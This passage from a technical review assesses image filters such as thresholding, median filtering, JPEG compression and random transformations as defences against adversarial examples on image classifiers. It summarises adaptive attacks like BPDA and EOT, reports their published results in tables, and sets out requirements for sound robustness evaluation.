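| Rounding (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| 2 × 2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector with both filters | 4.76 | 0.601 |

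The median filter gave almost no protection. A 5 × 5 median even made MNIST digits easier to attack, reducing the average change to 0.61.

On CIFAR-10, evading the detector took a smaller change to the image than defeating rounding alone. An image that evades the detector usually has to fool the classifier after rounding too, so the attack on rounding alone probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

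Xu and colleagues replied that this attack had targeted an earlier version of their detector, whose alarm level was 0.3076. The new detector's level for MNIST was 0.0029, about a hundred times stricter. They ran He and colleagues' code against the new detector with their own MNIST network, then tried two variations. The first limited how much any pixel could change. The second drew the binary filter's cutoff at random from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, because an attacker's search depends on knowing the exact filter. The table gives the attacker's success rate for three goals.

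| Test on MNIST | Any wrong label | Next class | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff, no limit on changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed cutoff, changes of at most 0.3 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cutoff, no limit | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attack aimed at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Random cutoffs were much less effective once the attacker prepared for them. When targeting the least-likely class, the attack on three cutoffs succeeded more often than the original attack on a fixed one. However, it required larger changes to the images, and Xu and colleagues describe many of the results as unrecognisable or suspicious.

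A fair comparison would use the detector's real alarm level and look for the best perturbation within a stated budget. *Learning to Verify* (2026) similarly recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that perturbations stay within their limits, and reporting how often the attack succeeds. Neither side's MNIST test fully meets this standard.

Xu and colleagues are right that 100% success means little without a limit on the size of the perturbation. An average L2 change of 4.76 equals turning about 23 pixels from black to white, and is more than three times the limit of 1.5 that Schott and colleagues used on MNIST. But the 1% is probably too low, because Xu and colleagues appear to have clipped the finished perturbations to 0.3 instead of searching again within that limit. In experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Schott and colleagues, adaptive attacks designed for the 0.3 limit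 fooled thresholded MNIST networks on roughly 19–36% of images. Evading the detector is harder, since the attacker must also fool the unfiltered and median-filtered branches, so the true success rate may lie between 1% and that range.

On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues have the stronger case. An L2 change of 0.601 is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 3 grey levels, well below the usual limit of 8. Their attacked images had an average score of 0.168, lower than the 0.225 for clean images. Xu and colleagues later set the CIFAR-10 alarm level at 1.1402, which is more lenient than 0.3076. Their final detector added non-local means and used five-bit rounding, but they didn't run the adaptive attack on it because they had no suitable implementation of non-local means.

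### Stronger attacks that ignore the detector

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested that final detector with attacks that did not use its filters. They kept Xu and colleagues' networks and alarm levels, but increased κ, the margin by which the wrong class's score has to exceed the others. The attacks were the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack and EAD, a variant that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes and so tends to concentrate them in fewer pixels.

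The table shows how often the untargeted attacks both fooled the classifier and escaped detection, followed by the average L2 norm of the change.

| Dataset and margin | Carlini–Wagner L2 | EAD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, κ = 10 | 0%; 1.96 | 24%; 2.29 |
| MNIST, κ = 20 | 15%; 2.47 | 80%; 2.77 |
| MNIST, κ = 40 | 87%; 3.59 | 97%; 3.80 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 10 | 32%; 0.27 | 46%; 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10, κ = 30 | 78%; 0.71 | 78%; 0.88 |
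| CIFAR-10, κ = 50 | 96%; 1.42 | 94%; 1.55 |

Xu and colleagues had used a margin of 10 only for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks. At that margin, Sharma and Chen's targeted attacks also failed completely on CIFAR-10, but their untargeted attack escaped detection on about a third of images. The high detection rates for Carlini–Wagner attacks therefore depended partly on whether the attacks were targeted.

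At higher margins, the classifier is so confident in the wrong label that it keeps it after filtering, as in the third row of the worked example. On CIFAR-10 this doesn't take a very large change. The perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.42, less than the 1.74 from changing every colour value by 8 grey levels, although some individual pixels changed by much more than 8 levels.

The MNIST results are weaker evidence against the detector. Sharma and Chen describe the changes from EAD as visually minimal, but at κ = 40 the most altered pixel in each image changed by 0.97 on average, almost the full range from black to white. Iterated FGSM needed changes of up to 0.9 to reach 100% success, and Sharma and Chen acknowledge that those were clearly visible.

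### Choosing the filter by entropy

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, built a similar detector that adjusts its filter to each image. They objected that the early version of feature squeezing needed attacked images to set its alarm level. Their detector rejects an image if filtering changes its predicted label, so it needs no alarm level.

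It selects the filter by the image's entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey level i. An image that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1, while one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. For colour images, the detector averages the entropies of the three channels. It then filters as follows:

- **Below 4:** round to two levels.
- **From 4 to 5:** round to four levels.
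- **Above 5:** round to six levels, then average over a cross-shaped window seven pixels wide and high. For each pixel, keep either the rounded value or the averaged one, whichever is closer to the original.

Simple images get the coarsest rounding because an attacker usually has to change them more, and because they stay recognisable with fewer shades.

Against oblivious attacks, the detector caught 95.00% of 21,673 attacked images from MNIST and ImageNet, with false alarms on 2.13% of clean ones. The overall false-alarm rate mostly reflects MNIST, where it was about 1%. It was about 7% on ImageNet, where the test used only three classes of photograph. Some false alarms came from ambiguous images. In one case, the classifier labelled a picture of mixed fruit "pineapple" with less than 20% confidence, and filtering changed the label to "lemon".

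This detector also did worse against larger perturbations. Raising the FGSM budget on ImageNet from 1 to 2 grey levels cut its detection rate from 89.6% to 78.9%. Liang and colleagues tested Carlini–Wagner L2 attacks only up to a margin of 4, far below the margins that defeated feature squeezing. They left L0 attacks to future work because such large changes are hard to remove by filtering alone.

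They also ran an adaptive attack on 1,000 MNIST digits. To succeed, it had to produce a wrong label that stayed the same after filtering, which it did for 67.37% of the digits. They argued that this improved on earlier detectors, which such attacks had almost completely defeated. But most MNIST digits have low entropy, so the filter essentially just thresholds them. Work by He et al. had already produced digits whose wrong predictions barely changed under both thresholding and median filtering, so a more thorough search would probably have succeeded more often.

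Later reviews gave the method less attention than feature squeezing. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) considered it limited to very small perturbations and called for more tests with iterative attacks, although Liang and colleagues had already tested it against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues described the method but didn't test it.

### Detector tests in 2026

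Researchers still propose filters as detectors, especially for small devices. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) tested filters against FGSM on EfficientNetB0, a compact network. Filtering lowered accuracy on clean images by an average of 24.1 percentage points and almost never restored the correct label on attacked ones. A 5 × 5 median filter lowered clean accuracy by 44.8 points and corrected no attacked images.

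Mukta and colleagues interpret this gap as a strong detection signal, but a detector needs the opposite pattern. If filtering changes predictions on clean images but not on attacked ones, the detector gives the clean images high scores and flags them. Filtering might still have switched the attacked images from one wrong label to another, which would raise their scores too, but the experiment didn't measure scores or detection rates. The perturbations were also only about an eighth of a grey level, too small for an ordinary eight-bit image file to store.

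In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) used feature squeezing as a baseline on CIFAR-10, with only a 2 × 2 median filter and a false-alarm setting of 20%. The table shows how often this baseline correctly classified images as attacked or clean. Guessing would score 50%.

| Attack | Accuracy of feature squeezing |
|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 86.0% |
| AutoAttack | 82.7% |
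| PGD | 74.4% |
| Adversarial patch | 67.8% |
| FGSM | 60.9% |
| One perturbation for all images | 53.7% |

The ranking resembles Xu and colleagues' 2017 results, in which Carlini–Wagner attacks were easy to detect and FGSM attacks were hard. A detector that used all three of their filters might have done better.

Kaul and colleagues' own detector also uses rounding, but with irregular steps. It rescales each pixel value to a whole number and rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime, depending on a secret bit. It then compares the input's nearest images in the network's internal representation before and after rounding. Its accuracy was above 95% for all the attacks in the table. It fell to 84–90% on three datasets under adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew the method but not the secret bits and optimised over their possible values.

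## What happens when the attacker takes the filter into account?

A filter can raise accuracy in a test by removing perturbations or by hiding the loss gradient that the attacker uses to find them. If it only hides the gradient, the harmful perturbations still exist, and the protection lasts until the attacker finds another way to search for them. Many filters that did well against oblivious attacks turned out to depend largely on hiding the gradient.

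### What a filter does to the loss gradient

When a filter precedes a classifier, the loss gradient for a pixel is, by the chain rule, the rate at which the filtered image changes with that pixel multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the filtered image. Under thresholding, the first rate is zero unless the pixel is right at the cutoff, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, however sensitive the classifier is.

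FGSM then returns the original image, because the sign of a zero gradient is zero. PGD starts from a random point within the budget and never moves, so it tests the classifier only on random noise. An attacker can produce about 2⁴⁷ inputs from a typical MNIST digit, and the classifier may still misclassify some of them.

Some designers have seen the missing gradient as an advantage. In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) compressed each 8 × 8 block of an image at a randomly chosen JPEG quality. They argued that JPEG's rounding step makes the filter hard to optimise against, because an attacker can only estimate what that step does. Plain JPEG compression undid up to 98% of DeepFool's effect and SHIELD up to 94%, but the attacker in these tests knew the network and not the defence, so the figures don't show how well an attacker could do by estimating the rounding step.

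A median filter, by contrast, has a usable gradient. With an odd window, its output is a copy of one pixel in the window, so the loss gradient passes only to that pixel. Suppose a row of pixels has intensities 0.2, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the filter takes the median of each pixel and its two neighbours. The outputs for the middle three pixels are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. The 0.5 is copied from the third pixel, and both 0.6s are copied from the fourth. If the loss gradients at these outputs are 2, 1 and 3, the third pixel receives 2, the fourth receives 1 + 3 = 4, and the others receive zero.

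Each step of an attack changes only the pixels that the median filter selects, but changing them may cause the filter to select others. He et al. attacked feature squeezing by following gradients through the median filter in this way.

### BPDA on a single pixel

BPDA applies the real filter on the forward pass but computes the gradient through a smooth substitute. The simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1.

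Suppose an image has one pixel x and the filter thresholds it at 0.5. The classifier receives z, which is 0 or 1, and the wrong class leads the right one by

g(z) = 4z − 1

so the answer is wrong when g is positive. The pixel starts at 0.40, and the attacker may change it by up to 0.3 in steps of 0.04.

| Pixel x | Filtered value z | Lead of the wrong class | True gradient | BPDA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
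| 0.40 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.44 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.48 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.52 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The true gradient gives the attacker no direction. BPDA uses the classifier's slope at z, which is 4, as the slope for x. The first two steps don't change the output, but the attack keeps brightening the pixel until it crosses the cutoff.

BPDA can also fail. If the lead were g(z) = 4z² − z − 1, it would still be negative at z = 0 and positive at z = 1, so the attacker could still win by brightening the pixel. But the slope at z = 0 is −1, so BPDA would darken the pixel. Restarting from random points would help, because any start above 0.5 already gives the wrong answer. Thresholding makes this kind of failure more likely than gentler filters do, since the classifier's slope at 0 may be a poor guide to its output at 1.

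The identity is also a poor approximation of a filter that changes the image a lot, as the BPDA test of Local Gradients Smoothing showed.

The forward pass should use the real filter. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced BPDA, reports that using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes made the attack many times less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another.

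### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proof. Seven relied on what the researchers call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design deprives the attacker of a useful gradient. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks didn't reduce their accuracy below what the designers had reported.

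One of the nine was a set of five image transformations for ImageNet classifiers: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation, and quilting, which rebuilds an image from small pieces of clean images. The designers had reported over 60% accuracy under attack for the best of them. Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result, then attacked bit-depth reduction and JPEG using BPDA with the identity as the stand-in, and adjusted the attack for the other three. With the smallest budget the designers had considered, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% even for the strongest of the five and made the classifier output the attacker's chosen wrong label for every image. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' BPDA results for four-bit rounding on CIFAR-10.

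Thermometer encoding, which lists the levels that each pixel exceeds, is even closer to thresholding. Athalye and colleagues approximated each cutoff with a ramp that starts rising where the pixel passes it.

The table compares accuracy in the designers' own tests with accuracy under the new attacks, for four defences that process the image before classification.

| Defence | Dataset | Designers' tests | New attack |
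|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Combining thermometer encoding with adversarial training had seemed to raise accuracy to 80%, but the new attack cut this to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50% in the same comparison. The combined network had trained on a weak attack, so it hadn't learned to resist a strong one.

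There had been a warning sign in the designers' own results. Perturbations computed on a different network reduced the combined defence to 67%, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list this among five signs that a defence is hiding the gradient:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success.
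- Random sampling finds misclassified images where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Raising the budget doesn't raise the success rate.

These signs can't prove that a defence is sound. A search may be poor in ways that none of them reveals.

### Averaging over random filters

If the system chooses its filter at random for each image, an attack built for one choice may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) targets the average instead. At each step, the attacker draws m filters T₁, …, T_m from the same distribution as the defender and follows

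(1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓJ(Tⱼ(x), y)

where J is the classifier's loss on the filtered image. Changes that help against only one filter tend to cancel, while those that help against most of them add up.

The random resizing defence in the table enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size below 331 pixels and pads it with zeros at a random position. Its designers tested the defence by attacking a small, fixed set of these patterns, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to the fixed set. EOT with a budget of 8 grey levels reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

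Randomness can restore the gradient that thresholding removes. With the random cutoff that Xu and colleagues tried, a pixel's chance of turning white was about 5% at an intensity of 0.40, 50% at 0.50 and about 95% at 0.60, so its average output rises smoothly with its intensity. For a linear classifier, an attacker can follow the slope of this average. Averaging the gradients of individual thresholds doesn't work, because each is zero, so the attacker has to use the formula for the average or combine EOT with BPDA.

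### Changing what the attacker knows

Shaham and colleagues tested the same filters at three levels of attacker knowledge, using 1,000 images from a 2017 competition. The filters included JPEG compression, a low-pass filter and soft-thresholding of wavelet coefficients, but not pixel thresholding or median filtering.

The black-box test applied perturbations computed on Inception v3 to its successor, Inception v4. Perturbations with an L2 norm below about 8% of the image's norm lowered accuracy only modestly, so the filters had little accuracy to recover. Larger perturbations lowered accuracy more. At these sizes, JPEG helped against FGSM and iterated FGSM, while soft-thresholding helped against iterated FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

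In the gray-box test, the attacker had the gradients of Inception v3 itself but didn't know about the filter. Much smaller perturbations were now enough to fool the network. JPEG was usually the best filter, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.6% to 88.3%, while soft-thresholding lowered it to 91.1%.

The white-box test used two attacks that took the filter into account. One was BPDA with the identity as the stand-in. The other, the filtered gradient attack, keeps only the part of the loss gradient that the filter would let through. If the columns of D are the wave patterns that a low-pass filter retains, the attacker replaces the gradient ∇ₓJ with

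D Dᵀ ∇ₓJ

so that the perturbation doesn't spend its budget on patterns that the filter will discard. JPEG again did best under both attacks.

That ranking is weak evidence about security, because both attacks took a single step. BPDA usually needs more steps than an ordinary attack, since its gradients are only approximately right. Athalye and colleagues broke JPEG compression with an iterated version. The filtered gradient attack also undoes some of its own smoothing. It keeps only the sign of each entry in the smoothed gradient, which creates abrupt jumps between +ε and −ε and puts some fine detail back into the perturbation.

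In *Search Space of Adversarial Perturbations against Image Filters*, Dang and Matsui (2020) perturbed three photographs until Inception v3 labelled them "street sign", limiting the L1, L2 or L∞ norm of the change (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute pixel changes). Despite the paper's title, they didn't include the filter in the attack, and applied Gaussian and median filters only afterwards. The table shows the probability that the network gave to the correct label after a 5 × 5 median filter.

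| Photograph | Unattacked | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine | 0.857 | 0.827 | 0.804 | 0.064 |
| Keyboard | 0.400 | 0.451 | 0.383 | 0.267 |
| Computer mouse | 0.924 | 0.884 | 0.793 | 0.218 |

The filter reduced the probability of "street sign" to 0.001 or less in every case, but after the L∞ attacks it restored little confidence in the correct label. A 3 × 3 median filter was weaker still, and the classifier gave "street sign" a probability of 0.9 for the attacked mouse image. These results fit the median filter's weakness against small changes to every pixel. However, Dang and Matsui note that the L∞ attacks also degraded the images more, so the results may differ between norms partly because the perturbations differed in strength. Three photographs are also too few to estimate accuracy.

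### Attackers who see only the answers

An attacker without the model's weights can't compute its loss gradient, so a defence that hides the gradient is no added obstacle. The attacker can, for example, craft a perturbation on a substitute network and transfer it to the model, which worked against thermometer encoding. The attacker can also put a copy of the suspected filter in front of the substitute.

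The attacker can also query the system with a label-only attack such as the Boundary Attack. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced it, argues that simple defences hinder such attacks less than they hinder attacks that use gradients or class probabilities.

Filters do hinder label-only attacks if the attacker doesn't know which filter is in use. These attacks try many nearby images and waste queries when the filter gives several of them the same output, as the median filter did in Gao and colleagues' scaling attacks. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, attacked a ResNet-18 on ImageNet through various preprocessing steps. For some steps, the average perturbation was about seven times as large as with no preprocessing.

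The attacker removes this advantage by applying the filter to each trial image before sending it. If the filter rounds pixel values, for example, the trial image is already rounded, and rounding it again changes nothing. The attacker therefore knows exactly what the classifier received and can estimate a gradient for the filtered image. Finally, the attacker searches for the smallest change to the original photograph that produces the same filtered result.

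The table gives the average L2 norm of the perturbations, so smaller numbers mean stronger attacks. QEBA is related to HopSkipJump but searches among fewer directions.

| Preprocessing and attacker | HopSkipJump, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted | QEBA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 32.2 | 19.1 |
| Rounding to 4 bits, unaware | 9.7 | 63.7 | 56.4 |
| Rounding to 4 bits, aware | 3.1 | 39.3 | 28.8 |
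| JPEG at quality 60, unaware | 9.2 | 63.2 | 52.7 |
| JPEG at quality 60, aware | 1.5 | 25.1 | 21.0 |

Once the attacker knew about the rounding, it gave no protection against the untargeted attack and only a little against the targeted ones. The untargeted attack even needed a smaller change than it did without a filter. A likely reason is that the attacker only has to push a pixel just past a cutoff, and the rounding then enlarges the change. With QEBA, the unaware attacker's progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries, well short of what the aware attack achieved.

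The attacker can identify the filter through queries too. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one grey level in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. These images are so close to the class boundary that almost any change to what the classifier receives is likely to alter a label. The attacker then guesses a filter and changes both images in ways that the guessed filter would erase. The labels stay the same if the guess is right, and at least one will probably change if it is wrong.

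Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini queried public models hosted by Hugging Face to identify their preprocessing. They needed an average of 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG quality setting, and 632 for an arbitrary resizing step. When they considered only common sizes, resizing took about 49 queries. An attacker has to identify the preprocessing only once and can then attack any number of images.

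The experiments didn't include a median filter, which an attacker should be able to identify easily. Knowing about the filter might help the attacker less, since a second pass of a median filter can change the image again. The same is true of a neural-network denoiser that the experiments did include. Knowing about the denoiser reduced the average perturbation needed from 24.4 to 10.5, still well above the 3.6 needed without any filter.

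### Random mixtures of many filters

If an attacker can adapt to one filter, a defender might combine so many that no single perturbation works against them all. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. Their system, BaRT, applies a random set of transformations to each image, in random order and with random settings. The transformations include JPEG compression, added noise, swirling, zooming, colour changes and denoising filters. Raff and colleagues considered each one weak on its own, but reported that the combination achieved up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work. They tested perturbations as large as 32 grey levels.

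The original evaluation of BaRT was more careful than most, since it combined EOT with BPDA. However, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that it included no black-box attacks. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) also found a weakness in the white-box attack by rebuilding BaRT and changing only how the attack computed gradients. These tests used Imagenette with a perturbation budget of 16 grey levels.

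| Gradient used in the attack | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Small networks trained to imitate the transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Raff and colleagues trained small networks to stand in for the transformations, but attacks that used them did worse than attacks that ignored the transformations. Each output pixel of these networks depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so they can't imitate a crop that moves pixels across a 224-pixel image. The networks had also trained on untouched photographs, but during the attack they received images that other transformations had already altered, so errors built up from one transformation to the next.

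Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner automatically tuned the mixture to make the defence as robust as they could, using only differentiable transformations. They also improved the attack. The main difficulty is that gradients differ between random draws, so their average is noisy. The new attack averages the logits over several draws before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that vary less between draws, and uses momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next.

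| Attack on the tuned mixture | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT attack | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, the defence appeared robust almost entirely because the attack searched poorly for adversarial images. AutoAttack, the usual attack for testing deterministic classifiers, was nearly useless, partly because it stops as soon as an image fools the classifier once. An attacker facing a random defence needs an image that fools the classifier on most random draws. An adversarially trained network without any filter scored 37.1% on Imagenette and 45.3% on CIFAR-10.

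### Why randomness trades away its own benefit

A larger mixture might still resist attack, but *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) argues against that approach in general. The paper first shows that many random defences are so predictable that attackers don't need EOT. Against random resizing and padding, ordinary PGD succeeded on every image after 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the published EOT attack. Each of PGD's many small steps uses a new random draw, so the attack averages over the randomness anyway. EOT became worthwhile only when the defence added much stronger noise.

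A strongly random filter makes the classifier less accurate on clean images, so designers train the classifier on filtered images to recover the lost accuracy. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence. If the classifier f gives the same answer for every random draw of the filter T, so that f(T(x)) = f(x), then an attack on f alone also works on the defended system.

They illustrate the argument with images that consist of a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier uses the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The table gives the values of their formulas for σ = 1 and an attack budget of 0.5.

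| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Classifier adjusted to the shift | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted, with a vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which counts only images that the system classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, the random shift helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as the classifier adapts. Voting over many draws averages out the randomness and restores the original classifier, along with its weaknesses. The last column counts all images, and by that measure the defence never helps and only makes the system wrong more often before the attack begins.

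The same pattern appeared in experiments with up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette. Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

Random filters can still slow an attacker who has few queries and doesn't know the transformations, because they add noise to the search. In a companion article, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), Gao and colleagues report finding no evidence that such defences work in the white-box setting. They make an exception for randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an image to certify the classifier's answer.

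### What a sound evaluation requires

No fixed set of attacks is enough to determine whether a filter works. The thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 needed different attacks, and AutoAttack's failure against random transformations shows that a ready-made collection can mislead. But the studies above support some definite requirements for testing a filter.

- **State the claim precisely.** It should give the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues say that the attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to query the system. The random values drawn for a particular image may stay secret, but not their distribution.
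- **Attack the whole system.** The real filter belongs in every forward pass. The attack should use exact gradients where they exist, as with a median filter, and compare several stand-ins where they don't, as with thresholding.
- **Tune simple attacks first.** More steps, smaller steps and random restarts may be enough, as Gao and colleagues found. If so, a failed EOT attack says more about its settings than about the defence.
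- **Include attacks that don't use the gradient.** If a transfer attack or a label-only attack does better than the white-box attack, the white-box attack needs more work.
- **Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero.** With no limit on the perturbation, an attacker can replace the image with one from another class, so any accuracy that remains must come from a failure of the search.

A claim of robustness shouldn't depend on how many steps the attacker takes. Athalye and colleagues argue that a system isn't more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The new attack on random transformations needed over a thousand steps before its success levelled off, so a test with a hundred would have made the defence look much stronger.

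Whenever designers change the filter after seeing the result of an adaptive attack, they also need to build a new attack for the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the held-out data on which researchers test a trained model.

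## What does a filter cost, and does it add anything to other defences?

Image filters take almost no time to run, but they can greatly reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Adding one to a stronger defence usually improves results in tests. The improvement is smaller under attacks that account for the filter, and researchers have tested only a few of these combinations against such attacks.

### Accuracy lost on ordinary images

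Mukta and colleagues applied six kinds of filter to 500 Tiny ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 and two compact networks, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, all classified correctly. Accuracy before filtering was therefore 100%. They report clean accuracy after filtering only for EfficientNetB0.

| Filter | Mildest setting | Middle setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur (width 0.5, 1, 2) | 91.8% | 74.0% | 63.2% |
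| JPEG (quality 90, 75, 50) | 91.0% | 84.2% | 80.4% |
| Rounding (6, 5, 4 bits) | 89.2% | 75.6% | 57.0% |
| Median (3 × 3, 5 × 5) | 79.4% | – | 55.2% |
| Shrinking and re-enlarging (to 75%, 50%) | 83.0% | – | 73.4% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 78.8% | – | – |

The average loss over these 14 settings is 23.1 percentage points, slightly less than the 24.1 that Mukta and colleagues state.

These losses are far larger than those in the feature-squeezing study, where four-bit rounding lowered a MobileNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.7% to 68.0%. The choice of images explains part of the difference. A filter normally corrects some of a network's mistakes while causing others, but it can only cause mistakes if the network already classifies every image correctly. This effect is probably too small to explain a loss of 43 points on its own.

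Mukta and colleagues compared all three networks on images attacked with FGSM, using a budget of about an eighth of a grey level. The attacker didn't know about the filters. The table gives the share of attacked images on which each filter restored the correct label.

| Filter | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
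| Gaussian blur, width 2 | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Median, 5 × 5 | 22.1% | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Shrinking to 50% | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 save computation with depthwise-separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately before mixing them. Mukta and colleagues suggest that this makes the attacker's changes more consistent across channels, so even a weakened perturbation pushes the network towards a wrong answer. In ResNet-50, by contrast, shortcuts carry coarse information past some of the layers. Mukta and colleagues haven't tested this explanation. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since EfficientNetB0 has more parameters than MobileNetV2 and did worse.

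The EfficientNetB0 figures need particular caution. A standard measure of similarity between the clean and attacked images gave about 51 decibels for the other two networks, as expected for such a small change, but 4.56 decibels for EfficientNetB0 at every budget. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal rescaling of its input. A mismatch in scale might also have made the network look more fragile than it is.

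They also present their study as the first test of such filters on depthwise-separable networks, but the feature-squeezing study had already tested a median filter on MobileNet, which is one of these networks. The filter corrected MobileNet's predictions for most of the images from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attacks, so compact networks can benefit from a filter, at least against some oblivious attacks.

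### What retraining can recover

Filtering can remove information that the classifier needs, or change it into a form that the classifier wasn't trained to use. Retraining on filtered images helps only with the second problem.

Suppose a classifier uses the contrast between neighbouring threads to tell coarse cloth from fine cloth. The contrast is 0.3 for coarse cloth and 0.1 for fine, and the classifier's cutoff is 0.2. A blur halves the contrasts to 0.15 and 0.05, so the classifier labels everything "fine". Retraining moves the cutoff to 0.1 and restores full accuracy. If the blur had removed all the contrast, no cutoff would work.

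In this example, retraining also removes any protection. Without the blur, an attacker has to lower the contrast of coarse cloth by 0.1 to reach the cutoff. With the blur and the new cutoff, the attacker has to lower the filtered contrast by only 0.05, but this still takes a change of 0.1 in the original image. A filter in front of a retrained classifier helps only if it shrinks the attacker's change more than it shrinks the difference between the classes.

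Retraining on filtered images rarely recovers all the lost clean accuracy. Stalder and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network on images smoothed with a bilateral filter. Its clean accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 74.5% without the filter. Accuracy fell much further with Borji's edge maps, which discard more of the image.

### Computing time

Mukta and colleagues timed three of their filters on an ordinary processor. Rounding took 0.02 milliseconds per image, Gaussian blur 0.15 and JPEG compression 0.74. Classifying one image took 390 milliseconds with MobileNetV2 and 844 with ResNet-50, so even JPEG added less than 0.2% to that time. They give no time for the median filter.

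Using filters to detect attacks takes much more computation, because the classifier has to run again on every filtered copy. A detector with three filters needs four classifications per image, which would take MobileNetV2 about 1.6 seconds instead of 0.4.

### Thresholding in front of an adversarially trained network

A filter changes only the image, so a defender can also use it with an adversarially trained network. Xu and colleagues tested this combination on all 10,000 MNIST test digits, putting a binary filter in front of a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method on PGD images with an L∞ budget of 0.3.

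At perturbation budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, adversarial training alone did better than the filter alone. At 0.4, a larger budget than the one used in training, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14.84%. The filter with an ordinary network reached 87.60%, and combining the two defences gave 94.21%.

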